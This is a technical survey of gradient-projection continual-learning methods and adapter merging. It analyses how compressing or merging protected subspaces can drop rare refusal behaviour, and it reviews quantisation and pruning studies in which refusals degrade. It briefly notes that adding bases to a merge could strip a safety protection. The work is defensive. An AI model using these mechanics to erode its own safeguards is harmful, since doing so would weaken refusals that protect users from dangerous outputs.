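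The limit for CIFAR-100 was fairly strict, at about 18° in convolutional layers and 26° in fully connected ones. In the earlier ten-direction layer, the new task's gradients lie 37° from e₅, so ROGO would keep e₅ protected at those settings, although relaxing it would let the whole gradient through.

Inside the relaxing space, ROGO does not give the new task a free hand. If V is a basis of that space, the layer's weights become

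W(I − VVᵀ) + WVSVᵀ,

where S is a small square matrix that starts as the identity. Training adjusts S, so the new task can rescale and recombine what the layer already does with those directions. A penalty of β times the squared distance between S and the identity discourages large changes without ruling them out.

ROGO chooses which directions to relax without checking how heavily the old tasks use them, so it can relax one of the most heavily used. Only the penalty then limits the damage. When the task ends, the trainer folds S into the weights and blocks the whole subspace again. Any harm to old behaviour remains, because the restored protection preserves the altered weights. The next task gets its own relaxing space, so the method frees capacity only temporarily.

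### Stability and plasticity subspaces

In *Rethinking Gradient Projection Continual Learning*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues instead divide protected directions by whether more than one task uses them. Their method, Space Decoupling, intersects each new task's subspace with the combined subspace of the tasks before it and collects the results in a stability subspace. The rest of the protected subspace, perpendicular to the stability subspace, is the plasticity subspace. The energy threshold is stricter for the stability subspace, at 99%, than for the plasticity subspace, at 94%.

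In the ten-direction layer, tasks A and B share only e₁ exactly, so e₁ alone forms the stability subspace. Although e₄ and b are only 10° apart, an exact intersection contains neither, so both fall into the looser part along with everything that only one task uses.

Zhao and colleagues justified the split by measuring how much of a new gradient falls inside each old task's subspace and adding this up over the tasks. They found higher totals per direction in the stability subspace, but this result is nearly guaranteed because the measure counts a direction twice if it belongs to two tasks.

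Their accuracy tests are more informative. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, loosening the constraint on the stability subspace raised forgetting from 0.9 to 2.9 points, while loosening it on the plasticity subspace raised it only to 1.3. (The paper's chart attributes these figures to changing the energy threshold and its text to changing the projection strength, but the comparison supports the split either way.) On twenty CIFAR-100 tasks, choosing the same number of strictly protected directions by energy instead of overlap reduced final accuracy from 80.4% to 78.3% and raised forgetting from 0.8 to 1.9 points. Cutting GPM's basis to the size of Space Decoupling's by keeping only its highest-energy directions also made forgetting much worse. Energy alone therefore seems a poor guide to which directions a trainer can safely drop.

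Space Decoupling also lets through only 0.005% of the gradient in the plasticity subspace and 0.0001% in the stability subspace. On the twenty-task sequence, truncation alone accounted for most of the gain, raising accuracy from 77.5% to 80.0% with slightly less forgetting. Letting this gradient through without truncation raised accuracy to 78.4%, a gain within the variation between runs.

### Results against Gradient Projection Memory

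These three methods date from a period when researchers tested continual learning mainly on small image networks. In the CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet tests, each task had its own classifier, and researchers specified which task each test image belonged to. Forgetting below is the average drop, in percentage points, from a task's accuracy just after training on it to its accuracy after the final task.

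| Method and benchmark | Final accuracy, GPM | Final accuracy, new method | Forgetting, GPM | Forgetting, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGP, CIFAR-100 (10 tasks) | 72.5% | 76.1% | about 0 | about 1 |
| SGP, miniImageNet (20 tasks) | 60.4% | 62.8% | about 0 | 1.5 |
| ROGO, CIFAR-100 (10 tasks) | 72.5% | 74.0% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| ROGO, miniImageNet (20 tasks) | 60.4% | 63.7% | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| ROGO, permuted digits (10 tasks) | 93.9% | 94.2% | 3.3 | 2.4 |
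| ROGO, seven mixed datasets | 77.5% | 77.9% | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Space Decoupling, CIFAR-100 (10 tasks) | 72.5% | 73.5% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Space Decoupling, CIFAR-100 (20 tasks) | 77.5% | 80.7% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Space Decoupling, miniImageNet (20 tasks) | 60.4% | 62.4% | 0.7 | 0.6 |

SGP has higher final accuracy than GPM in every row. Its largest gain is on CIFAR-100, but Saha and Roy list a learning rate of 0.05 for SGP and 0.01 for GPM there, so the scaling may not account for all of that gain. On miniImageNet, where the learning rates matched, the gain was 2.4 points.

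On the digit sequence, relaxation did not improve learning of new tasks, although GPM fills the network's second layer after six tasks and relaxation might be expected to help most there. ROGO's accuracy on new tasks was slightly lower than GPM's (96.3% against 96.6%), and its small advantage at the end came from less forgetting.

### Language models

Direct comparisons of these three methods with GPM on language models are hard to find. The survey *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) lists SGP and ROGO among the remedies for lost plasticity, but *Muon-OGD* (2026) cites O-LoRA, Sculpting Subspaces and OSFT as recent projection methods for language models. Sculpting Subspaces also uses truncation, since it blocks only the directions with high singular values, but it takes these directions from the model's weights instead of from old inputs.

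Graded protection appears in newer work. *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) presents DeltaHippo, for language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Like SGP, it uses the energy of earlier inputs along each direction to set how freely the weights may change along that direction. DeltaHippo adjusts the scale for each task, using the noise level and the ratio of old to new experience, and its stored energies can fall as well as rise. *SafeAnchor* (2026) relaxes projection layer by layer around a subspace meant to preserve safety.

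The optimiser also affects whether these results carry over to language models, which are usually trained with Adam or a variant of it. When Saha and Roy passed projected gradients through Adam in a series of Atari games, both GPM and SGP forgot earlier games about as badly as a network with no protection. Projecting Adam's output instead of its input solved the problem, and SGP then accumulated 12% more reward than GPM over six games.

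*Spectral Imbalance Causes Forgetting in Low-Rank Continual Adaptation* (Gu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent test of how much strict projection impairs new learning. They trained LLaVA, a language model that also takes images, on a sequence of six tasks. Adding a strict constraint against updates along stored gradient directions to their method cut forgetting from 5.1 to 2.6 points and raised final accuracy from 70.2% to 72.1%. Those figures imply that accuracy just after training fell by less than a point, so relaxing the constraint could have recovered little on a sequence this short.

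Gu and colleagues' main idea is to reduce the other factor in the truncation bound, the size of the update. Ordinary LoRA concentrates most of an update's energy in a few directions. An update with energy 100 in one direction has ‖ΔW‖ = 10. Spreading that energy evenly over four directions lowers ‖ΔW‖ to 5 and cuts the bound on squared change by a factor of four. They forced all the singular values of each update to be equal, which reduced forgetting from 15.4 to 5.1 points with no directions protected. The bound offers one possible explanation, but they also found that balanced updates better withstand interference from later tasks.

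### The price in old-task accuracy

The published forgetting figures are too uncertain to show precisely how much compression increases forgetting. All three image papers give GPM the same final accuracy on miniImageNet, 60.4%, but they report its forgetting as roughly 0, 1.5 and 0.7 points. That spread is as large as the effects they attribute to their own methods. Yang and colleagues took GPM's final accuracy from its original paper and its forgetting from their own runs, and on CIFAR-100 the two figures are slightly inconsistent. If GPM and ROGO had the same accuracy on the first task, GPM must have ended near 71.4% in those runs, which would make ROGO's final gain 2.7 points instead of 1.6.

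Within each paper, the added forgetting looks modest. SGP's accuracy just after training exceeded GPM's by about 5 points on CIFAR-100 and 4 on miniImageNet, while its forgetting was about 1 and 1.5 points higher. It therefore lost 0.2 to 0.4 points on old tasks for each point gained on new ones. ROGO gained 3.7 points on new CIFAR-100 tasks with 0.7 points of added forgetting, a similar ratio. On miniImageNet, ROGO improved both new-task accuracy and forgetting. Adding Space Decoupling to GPM caused no measurable increase in forgetting.

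These rates come from settings that the researchers tuned, and they get worse as protection loosens further. ROGO's tests with different penalties on CIFAR-100 show this most clearly. The last column of the table adds the forgetting back to the final accuracy. It counts forgetting on only nine of the ten tasks because no training follows the last one.

| Penalty β | Final accuracy | Forgetting (points) | Accuracy just after training (calculated) |
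|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72.7% | 0.8 | 73.4% |
| 10 | 73.4% | 0.9 | 74.2% |
| 1 | 74.0% | 1.3 | 75.2% |
| 0 | 72.4% | 3.0 | 75.2% |

Reducing the penalty from 50 to 1 improved performance on new tasks by 1.8 points and added half a point of forgetting. Removing it altogether more than doubled the forgetting and brought no gain on new tasks. Opening more directions had a similar effect. At the loosest angle limit, ROGO relaxed between 35% and 81% of the protected directions in each layer. Forgetting rose to 3.0 points, while accuracy just after training was about half a point lower than at the best setting. The robot policies in *OrthoSkillVLA* also learned hardly any more when many more directions were opened. Loosening the protection beyond a fairly small amount therefore increases forgetting with little or no benefit to new tasks.

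The averages also don't show how much the loss varied between tasks. In SGP's results, the earliest tasks lost the most performance and the latest lost almost none, as expected when small disturbances accumulate. If a developer protects refusal before training on any later task, refusal would be the earliest task and therefore the most exposed.

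## Why compression by variance can drop rare alignment behaviour

Refusal can drift gradually over later tasks, but the directions behind it may also never enter the compressed basis if few calibration examples call for it. The SVD ranks directions by their average energy over the calibration set, so a behaviour that is active on few inputs contributes little, even if it is strong on those inputs. An energy threshold can therefore discard a direction that determines how the model responds to them.

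### A refusal direction in numbers

Suppose a layer's inputs have a mean squared length, or energy, of 1,000, and one input in 1,000 is a harmful request. On that input, the activation along the refusal direction has a squared size of 100. On every other input it is zero. The direction's mean energy is then 0.1, or 0.01% of the total. A threshold that keeps 95% of the energy lets the trainer discard up to 50 units, enough for 500 directions of this size. Only a threshold above 99.99% guarantees that the refusal direction is kept, however the rest of the energy is spread.

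Whether truncation drops the refusal direction depends on how much variance the other directions carry. Suppose ten directions carry 90 units of variance each, ten carry 8 each, and 200 carry 0.1 each, with the refusal direction among the 200. A 95% threshold keeps the ten strongest and seven of the middle group, so it drops the refusal direction. A 99% threshold keeps the top twenty and half of the weak ones, so the refusal direction survives only by chance.

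After truncation at 95%, the part of the harmful request outside the protected subspace is at least 32% of its length, compared with about 21% for a typical input. The difference is not large, but the loss matters because the unprotected part determines whether the model refuses.

Adding safety examples to the calibration set can keep compression from dropping the refusal direction. If 10% of the examples are harmful requests, the direction's energy rises from 0.1 to 10. This makes it the eleventh strongest direction, so compression at the 95% threshold keeps it.

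But the same problem can occur within the safety examples. Suppose one in every hundred of them concerns sabotage of a power grid, and refusing those requests depends on a separate direction, again with a squared activation of 100. These requests make up one calibration example in 1,000, so their direction has an energy of 0.1 and truncation drops it. If all refusals share one direction, the common cases give it enough energy to be kept, which preserves refusals in the rare cases too.

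Tembine (2026), in *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis*, proves a general version of the argument. Principal component analysis (PCA) is an SVD performed after subtracting the mean. The paper constructs data for which PCA keeps over 99.9999% of the variance but erases all information about a rare class, so no classifier that reads the compressed data can do better than giving the same answer every time. The proof shows that such data can exist, but not how often real activations resemble it. Compressing a basis also does damage more slowly than in this example, because the language model still computes with every direction.

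*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, raises a similar concern about using PCA in practice. PCA looks for directions that vary a lot across all activations, but much of the information researchers want appears only in particular contexts. In recent benchmarks covered by the survey, PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and steering models.

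### What the argument assumes

The example assumed that ordinary inputs have no component along the refusal direction. If they instead have a constant component of −3, and harmful requests have one of +10, the direction's mean energy is about 9, nearly all of it from ordinary inputs. A 95% threshold would then keep the direction because of ordinary inputs rather than because of its role in refusal. PCA would rank the direction much lower because, unlike GPM's SVD, it subtracts the mean.

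The argument also assumes that later training will move the weights along the unprotected direction. A task without harmful requests or anything like them produces hardly any gradient there, so the same rarity that keeps the direction out of the basis also limits how much the weights change along it. Adam weakens this limit because it can enlarge small gradients.

The danger is greater when the new task's inputs activate the refusal direction, as security reports or medical questions about overdoses might. Training the model to answer these in full may produce a large gradient along that direction, and the compressed subspace no longer blocks it. A trainer can check for this before compressing by measuring how much energy the new task's inputs have along each direction due for removal.

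Some versions of GPM rank directions by gradient energy instead of activation energy. Gu and colleagues, for example, apply a 95% threshold to a combined snapshot of each task's gradients. Ranking by gradient energy could make a well-learned refusal even easier to lose, because the error signal in each gradient is close to zero when the model already refuses confidently. A direction used for refusal can then rank low even if the calibration set contains many harmful requests.

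### Evidence from quantisation

Most of the available evidence comes from compressing the model itself, either by quantising its weights or by pruning, which deletes weights or whole blocks of the network. Both resemble basis compression in that an engineer compresses something, checks an average measure, and may assume that rare behaviour has survived too. But quantising and pruning do not rank directions by energy, and they change the model's outputs immediately, whereas a smaller basis only changes which later updates get through.

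Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that assumption on six language models of up to about 7 billion parameters, running the same answer quality and safety tests on 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine combinations, quality stayed within 2 percentage points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. In the worst case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 8 points higher on similarity to reference answers, but its refusal rate fell by 68 points. When a second language model relabelled 11,470 of the answers, all nine cases stayed in the same category.

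Seven of the nine cases were among the eleven models compressed to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ. The GGUF format produced none at 4 bits or more. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to decide which rounding errors matter most, and general text contains few harmful requests. That would fit the rare-behaviour argument, but Kadadekar did not test this explanation.

Another of the study's results counts against the idea that quantisation simply deletes a weak refusal direction. In every quantised model whose internals Kadadekar examined, the refusal direction had a cosine above 0.97 with the original, even where refusals had collapsed. The study supports the conclusion that average quality is a poor guide to refusal, but not this explanation of how refusal is lost. A trainer therefore cannot confirm that refusal still works merely by checking that its direction is still in the basis.

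Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, gave 100 harmful prompts to six models before and after compression. They quantised each model to 8 bits and to 4 bits, and separately removed the smallest 10% and 20% of its weights. Of the 24 compressed versions, 23 answered at least one prompt that the original model had refused, and the worst answered 14 such prompts. They conclude that compression systematically degrades safety.

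Their figures also include the number of prompts whose outcome changed in either direction, so the number of new refusals can be found by subtraction. In the table, both percentages are assumed to refer to all 100 prompts.

| Model | 4-bit: refusals lost | 4-bit: refusals gained | 20% pruned: refusals lost | 20% pruned: refusals gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
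| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

Across all 24 versions, compression removed 125 refusals and added 145, so the models did not refuse less often overall. An overall refusal rate would miss that compression changed which requests they refused. The counts are rough because the keyword detector treated any answer containing words such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, even if the model gave a warning and then complied.

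### Evidence from pruning

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between an eighth and a quarter of the blocks from four language models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They chose the blocks that changed their inputs least on 126 calibration examples, a sixth of which came from a pool of safety prompts. Refusal rates on unsafe prompts still fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. Including safety examples did not preserve refusal when the selection rule did not measure how each block affected the answer.

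Function calling (producing correctly formed requests to other software) and mathematics were more fragile than refusal, keeping at most 7% of their original scores in every model. Each had as many calibration examples as safety did, so rarity cannot be the only reason that compression destroys an ability.

Dhoka and colleagues then briefly retrained the pruned models to repair them. One repaired Qwen model kept 99% of its original safety score but refused only 50% of unsafe prompts, down from 97%. The score averages refusals of unsafe prompts with answers to harmless ones, and the repaired model answered harmless prompts much more often, which hid the loss of refusals.

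Other studies have found that pruning can leave refusals intact or increase them. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) ranked the weights of Mistral-7B by how much they contributed to unsafe answers relative to safe ones. Removing about 3% of the weights in stages cut unsafe answers from 22.8% to 1.2%. However, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 22.7% to 46%, and the model's general usefulness score fell from 8.1 to 7.1. An 8-bit version of the original model gave unsafe answers 20.7% of the time, so quantisation alone made little difference.

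*Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (Li, Wang and Duan, 2026) describes a way to prune models that take images as well as text. The method keeps the weights whose inputs become more active when the prompt includes a safety instruction, and removes others. With half the weights removed, LLaVA gave safe responses to 83.5% of harmful queries on average, up from 78% before pruning.

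They also tried three standard pruning methods that do not target safety-related weights. Removing half the weights with these methods lowered LLaVA's rate to about 70% but raised that of another model, InstructBLIP, from 87% to between 88% and 96%. Some of that rise may reflect damage, since a garbled answer can also count as safe. Compression evidently does not always weaken refusal, and LLaVA's results suggest that a method designed to find safety-related weights can preserve refusal when a general method does not.

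### Calibrating each behaviour separately

A trainer can apply the same lesson to a protected basis by calibrating the compression separately on examples of each behaviour. On harmful requests alone, the refusal direction in the example accounts for 100 of the 1,000 units of energy, so compression that keeps more than 90% of the energy must keep at least part of that direction.

Chen and Song (2022), in *Class Gradient Projection For Continual Learning*, do this for classes of images. They argue that when the classes in a task differ greatly, a single SVD of all their activations can miss directions that some classes need. Their method applies GPM's procedure, including its threshold, to each class separately. If the average activations of two classes point in similar directions, it computes one set of directions for both. Together with a change to the training loss, this improved on earlier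 methods by 2.0% on CIFAR-100. Every class in CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, so pooling may miss needed directions even when no class is rare.

Separate calibration can still fail if the trainer counts energy that the old basis already covers, as GPM does. Suppose the refusal direction carried only 30 of the 1,000 units on harmful requests, and general language directions carried the other 970. If the old basis already included those general directions, it would cover 97% of the energy, and a 95% threshold would add no new directions. The trainer can avoid this by applying the threshold only to the energy outside the old basis, or by pairing each harmful request with a similar harmless one and using the difference between their activations, which removes most of what they have in common.

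This remedy requires a list of behaviours, because each hazard, such as power-grid sabotage, would need its own calibration set. There would be no set for a hazard that nobody had thought of.

### Ranking directions by their effect

A trainer can rank directions by their effect on the output instead of by energy alone. One way is to multiply each direction's energy by how strongly a change along it shifts the model's preference between refusing and answering. In the earlier example, the refusal direction would need 80 times the effect per unit of energy to rank equally with a direction with an energy of 8. *SafeAnchor* uses a related measure, Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to its parameters.

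A ranking based on average effect can still overlook a rare behaviour unless the trainer gives that behaviour extra weight. Tembine proposes two versions of PCA that weight the data towards rare, damaging events before finding directions. In the example, counting each harmful request 100 times would raise the refusal direction's energy from 0.1 to about 9, so the 95% threshold would keep it. Tembine proves that one version retains more information about rare events than ordinary PCA, and tests it on synthetic data and credit card fraud. To use either version for refusal, someone must first decide which events are damaging and how damaging they are.

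### Leverage scores

Leverage scores can identify unusual inputs without any labels. For calibration inputs x₁ to xₙ and singular directions v₁ to vₖ, the leverage of input i is

ℓᵢ = (xᵢ·v₁)²/σ₁² + … + (xᵢ·vₖ)²/σₖ²,

where σⱼ² is the total energy of all the inputs along vⱼ. Each term is the share of one direction's energy that comes from input i. Every score lies between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to k.

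If the calibration set in the example has 1,000 inputs and there are 220 directions in all, the average leverage is 220/1,000, or 0.22. The harmful request has a leverage of 1, the highest possible, because it is the only input with any component along the refusal direction. The trainer could add more requests like this one to the calibration set or compute a separate basis for them.

Whether leverage detects rare examples depends on which directions the sum includes. Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores*, used leverage to choose which past experiences a robot controller should revisit during training. In one of their simulations, a small group of rare points differed from the rest only along the direction with the eighth-largest variance. Leverage computed from fewer than the top eight directions picked the rare points no more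 often than chance. With all twenty directions, it picked them 2.6 times as often as chance, and with the eighth direction alone, 32.8 times as often. Leverage computed from a truncated basis therefore can't identify examples that differ from the rest only along the directions that truncation removed.

To find the right direction without labels, Saxena and Scheinker look for measurements with heavy tails, where a few values lie far from all the others. This did not work in their simulation of a robot arm that occasionally had to push an object around an obstacle. No single moment of those episodes looked unusual, and leverage raised success on those episodes only from 49% to 51%. Scoring 24-step stretches relative to the goal raised it to 69%. A method that scores one message at a time might similarly miss a harmful request spread over several innocent-looking messages.

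Leverage also cannot separate harmful requests from corrupted text or rare languages, so it is better used to choose examples for a person to review than to decide automatically what to protect.

### A minimum for each behaviour

The trainer can also reserve a minimum number of directions for each listed behaviour, however little energy they have. Eight directions for each of 20 behaviours would take up at most 160 of the 4,096 in a wide layer, or about 4%. These must come from outside the general basis, because otherwise directions for the ordinary language in the harmful requests could fill the whole quota. The right minimum is hard to know in advance and may differ between layers. The trainer also needs to test the model on a probe set of harmful requests after later updates, with separate results for each hazard, because refusals collapsed in some of Kadadekar's models even though the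 refusal direction barely changed.

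## Merging protected subspaces that overlap

A trainer who computes a separate basis for each behaviour ends up with lists of directions that partly overlap. For instance, twenty kinds of harmful request probably share the directions for the ordinary language in which people phrase them. Merging the lists by deleting the repeats saves memory but doesn't recover capacity, because the same directions stay blocked, as with e₁ in the ten-direction layer.

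GPM's running list contains no repeated directions to delete. With either kind of storage, the trainer can free a direction only by treating two nearby directions as one.

### The cost of treating near-overlap as overlap

Suppose two tasks each protect one direction, with an angle θ between them. The trainer replaces both with the direction halfway between them, which frees one direction. An input along either original direction is now at an angle of θ/2 to the protected one, so its exposure is sin(θ/2) and the share of its energy that loses protection is sin²(θ/2).

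Merging two directions that are 10° apart loses 0.8% of each one's energy. The loss is 6.7% at 30°, 25% at 60°, and 50% at 90°, where the directions do not overlap at all. A trainer who wants each original direction to keep 99% of its energy can merge pairs up to about 11° apart. For 95%, the limit is about 26°.

Pairs that close may be rare. The median angle between the two domains in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* is 86°, and merging a pair at that angle would leave 47% of the energy along each direction unprotected.

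Merging also makes it harder to retire a task later. Both tasks now depend on the halfway direction, so retiring one does not free that direction. The trainer can restore the other task's exact protection only from a saved copy of its original vector, and restoring the vector would not undo any updates made since the merge.

### Stacking two bases and truncating

For larger bases, the trainer can concatenate both into one matrix, C = [Q₁ Q₂], take its SVD, and keep the leading directions up to an energy threshold. *SafeAnchor* updates its safety basis this way.

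Principal angles determine which directions survive. Rotating the vectors within a basis leaves its subspace unchanged, so the trainer can choose them in pairs, a from one basis and b from the other, such that each pair meets at a principal angle θ and is perpendicular to every other pair. The squared singular values of C are the eigenvalues of CᵀC, which lists the inner products between all the columns. For one pair, that matrix is

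| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | cos θ |
| **b** | cos θ | 1 |

Its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 1 + cos θ and 1 − cos θ. They correspond to the directions a + b, which is the halfway direction, and a − b, which is the difference between the two. Each pair therefore contributes one strong direction and one weak one:

| Principal angle | Squared singular value, halfway direction | Squared singular value, difference | Energy each task loses if the rule drops the difference |
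|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 10° | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.8% |
| 30° | 1.87 | 0.13 | 6.7% |
| 60° | 1.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 90° | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The last column is half of the one before it, since 1 − cos θ equals 2 sin²(θ/2). Truncation therefore starts with the merges that lose the least, which is sensible, but it ranks directions only by how closely the two bases agree on them and ignores how important they are to either task. Every basis vector has length 1, so a direction that carried half of a task's activation energy counts the same as one that carried a thousandth.

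If two eight-vector bases share six directions, and the other two in each are perpendicular to everything else, the squared singular values are 2 for each shared direction and 1 for each of the four unshared ones, 16 in total. A 90% threshold requires 14.4. The shared directions contribute 12 and three unshared ones bring the total to 15, so the rule keeps nine of the ten distinct directions.

The discarded vector is arbitrary because the four unshared directions have equal singular values, so the SVD can return any set of four perpendicular vectors in the space they span. The discarded vector could be a direction that only one task uses, or a mixture of all four. Rounding errors may determine which vector is dropped.

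The more the bases overlap, the more easily truncation can drop directions that belong to only one of them. Suppose two 64-vector bases share 60 directions, and the remaining four in each are perpendicular to those in the other. The shared directions account for 120 of the 128 units, so a 95% threshold, which requires 121.6, keeps only two of the eight unshared directions. If one basis protected refusal and the other general conversation, the merge could lose most of the directions specific to refusal. When the trainer merges many bases at once, a direction counts once for each basis that contains it, so anyone who can add bases to the merge could cause truncation to drop a protection that few bases contain.

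Repeated merging discards information about how many tasks rely on each direction, because each merge outputs only a list of unit vectors. A direction that nine earlier tasks share then has the same weight as one that only the tenth task uses.

### Weighting by importance

The trainer can repair this by storing each direction's singular value and multiplying the vector by it before stacking:

C = [Q₁Σ₁ Q₂Σ₂].

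Here Σ₁ and Σ₂ are diagonal matrices of singular values. The SVD of this matrix ranks directions by their combined energy in the two tasks. Apart from what earlier truncation removed, the result is the same as pooling all the original activations and running one SVD. The method needs only one extra number per vector. If the calibration sets differ in size, the trainer should divide each task's energies by its number of examples, or the task with more examples will dominate.

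In the example with ten distinct directions, suppose each task has energy 2 along every shared direction. The unshared directions have energies of 8 and 6 in one task and 5 and 1 in the other. The total across both tasks is 44, so a 90% threshold requires 39.6. The rule again keeps nine directions but now drops the one with energy 1, which holds about 2% of the total.

If that weak direction carries refusal, however, weighting by energy guarantees that it is lost. The unweighted rule would have removed a quarter of its energy on average, assuming the discarded vector pointed in a random direction within the span of the four. The trainer could multiply the refusal energy by five to reflect its effect on behaviour, and the rule would then keep the refusal direction and drop part of what the two tasks share.

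Weighting also pulls the merged direction toward the stronger of two nearby directions, which reduces the total energy lost but can leave the weaker task much less protected. If the two directions are 30° apart and have energies of 9 and 1, the best single replacement lies 2.6° from the stronger one and 27.4° from the weaker one. The total energy lost is 0.23, compared with 0.67 for the direction halfway between them. The stronger task loses only 0.2% of its energy along its direction, but the weaker one loses 21%, whereas each would lose 6.7% with the halfway direction.

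### Merging the bases of similar classes

The class-by-class version of GPM in *Class Gradient Projection For Continual Learning* also merges the stored bases of two classes in a layer when the cosine between their average activations exceeds 0.7 (an angle below about 46°). For classes in the first task, the trainer still has both sets of activations, so the method pools them, runs one SVD, and replaces the two bases with the result. This automatically weights directions by energy.

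In later tasks, the activations of older classes are no longer available, so the method measures the new class's energy along every stored direction, ranks those directions together with the new ones, and selects from the top until it reaches the threshold. An old direction along which the new class has little energy ranks low, even if it is important for the older class. According to the paper's text, the selected directions become the basis for both classes, which could remove that old direction. The pseudocode instead appends the selected directions to the existing list, which would remove nothing.

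On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, keeping class bases separate gave a final accuracy of 69.2%, with forgetting of 0.1 points. Merging them raised final accuracy to 72.6% and forgetting to 1.6 points. Accuracy just after training on each task must therefore have risen by almost five points, from about 69.3% to 74.1%, so merging left considerably more capacity for new tasks.

GPM scored 72.3% in the same paper. Merging therefore mainly recovered the learning that class-by-class protection had prevented. A change to the training loss produced the further rise to the paper's final result of 74.3%. With that change, forgetting varied between 0.4 and 2.3 points for cosine limits from 0.5 to 0.9, and was lowest at 0.7. How much forgetting merging causes is therefore uncertain by a point or more.

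Similar average activations are weak evidence that two classes' subspaces overlap. Pictures of two kinds of animal may have nearly the same average activation but vary around it in different directions. The principal angles between the two bases would show this difference and how much protection each class could lose in a merge.

### Merging whole adapters

Merging two adapters changes the model's outputs immediately, unlike merging two bases, which doesn't change the current weights. Merging adapters can also free capacity in methods such as O-LoRA, where the old adapters' directions form the protected subspace. Fifteen adapters of rank 8 can reserve 120 input directions in a layer, while one merged adapter of rank 8 reserves only eight.

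Qiao and Mahdavi (2025), in *Merge before Forget*, keep a single adapter for the whole sequence. They first trained fifteen adapters separately and compared them. The A matrices, which determine the input directions an adapter reads, were much more alike across tasks than the B matrices, which turn those readings into outputs. Their method, SLAO, therefore treats the two differently. After task i, it replaces the merged A with the newest one and moves the merged B part of the way towards the new B:

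B ← B + (B_new − B)/√i.

SLAO starts each new task from the previous task's adapter. Its orthogonal initialisation makes the rows of the old adapter's A matrix perpendicular to one another without changing the space they span. The new task therefore starts in the directions that the last task used, whereas O-LoRA would push it away from them.

By the formula, the first task's B has a weight of less than 0.1% in the merged B after fifteen tasks. SLAO can still retain the first task because each later B starts from the one before and carries part of it forward. Most of the retention may therefore come from the starting point, and other results in the paper support this. Qiao and Mahdavi also tested KnOTS, which uses an SVD to express adapters in common directions before merging them, and LoRA-LEGO, which splits adapters into rank-one pieces and clusters similar pieces. These are the final accuracies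 for Llama-2-7B-chat on a short benchmark of text classification tasks and on a sequence of fifteen tasks:

| Merging method | Starting point for each task | Short benchmark | Fifteen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnOTS | New adapter | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| KnOTS | Previous task's adapter | 80.1% | 73.8% |
| LoRA-LEGO | New adapter | 68.4% | 56.9% |
| LoRA-LEGO | Previous task's adapter | 79.4% | 72.3% |
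| SLAO | New adapter | 65.7% | 59.6% |
| SLAO | Previous task's adapter | 80.4% | 74.8% |

Changing the starting point adds 11 to 16 points. With the better starting point, the three methods differ by at most 2.5 points. Merging still matters, because training one adapter through all fifteen tasks without merging reached only 68.7% and lost 17.2 points to forgetting, compared with 3.5 for SLAO.

SLAO also slightly outperformed O-LoRA, which reached 73.5% with 4.0 points of forgetting. Joint training reached 78.1%. On a more varied benchmark that included dialogue and summarisation, SLAO scored 37.2, O-LoRA 25.9 and joint training 45.2. In these tests, keeping the tasks' directions apart was no better than letting them share a few directions and averaging the results.

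Low forgetting does not by itself show that a merge worked. Qiao and Mahdavi applied OPCM to adapters. OPCM was designed for merging full models, and it makes each new update perpendicular to the merged model before adding it. Forgetting was only 3.9 points, but final accuracy was 50.5%, so the model must have learned much less to begin with. OPCM treats the adapter matrices A and B alike, which may explain part of the low accuracy.

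*CoDe-LoRA* (Liu, Fang and He, 2026) found an even stronger effect of the starting point with T5-large, an older language model. Training each adapter separately from the base model and then merging them gave 41.9% accuracy on four tasks and 11.1% on fifteen. The merged adapter no longer produced answers in the right format. Training through the merged adapter and updating it after each task gave 76.7% on four tasks and 66.3% on fifteen.

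Before merging, removing the overlapping parts of separately trained adapters by projection on both the input and output sides raised their accuracy to 58.0% on four tasks and 47.0% on fifteen. The same step lowered accuracy by about two points for adapters trained in sequence. Projection helps separately trained adapters because they interfere with one another enough. Adapters trained in sequence have already adjusted to one another, so it mostly removes useful changes.

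CoDe-LoRA's own merging rule removes overlap only on the output side. Let W be the merged adapter after t − 1 tasks, ΔW the change that task t makes to it, and U a basis for the output directions W already uses. The new merged adapter is

√((t − 1)/t) · W + (1/√t) · (ΔW − UUᵀΔW).

After t tasks, each task's contribution has a weight of 1/√t, so it is half its original size after four tasks and about a quarter after fifteen. This scaling stops the merged adapter from growing as tasks accumulate, and in a four-task test it raised the accuracy of this adapter alone from 60.3% to 75.6%. But it also weakens old contributions even when no tasks conflict.

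The output-side projection gives a weaker guarantee than GPM does. It does not make the update's input directions perpendicular to old inputs, so an old input can still activate the update. It only ensures that the resulting change lies in output directions the merged adapter did not already use, and later layers may still respond to that change.

Keeping the adapters separate gives a baseline for the cost of merging:

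| Version of CoDe-LoRA | Four tasks | Fifteen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Merged adapter alone | 75.6% | 65.0% |
| Separate adapters with a router | 79.3% | 76.5% |
| Both together | 80.4% | 79.1% |

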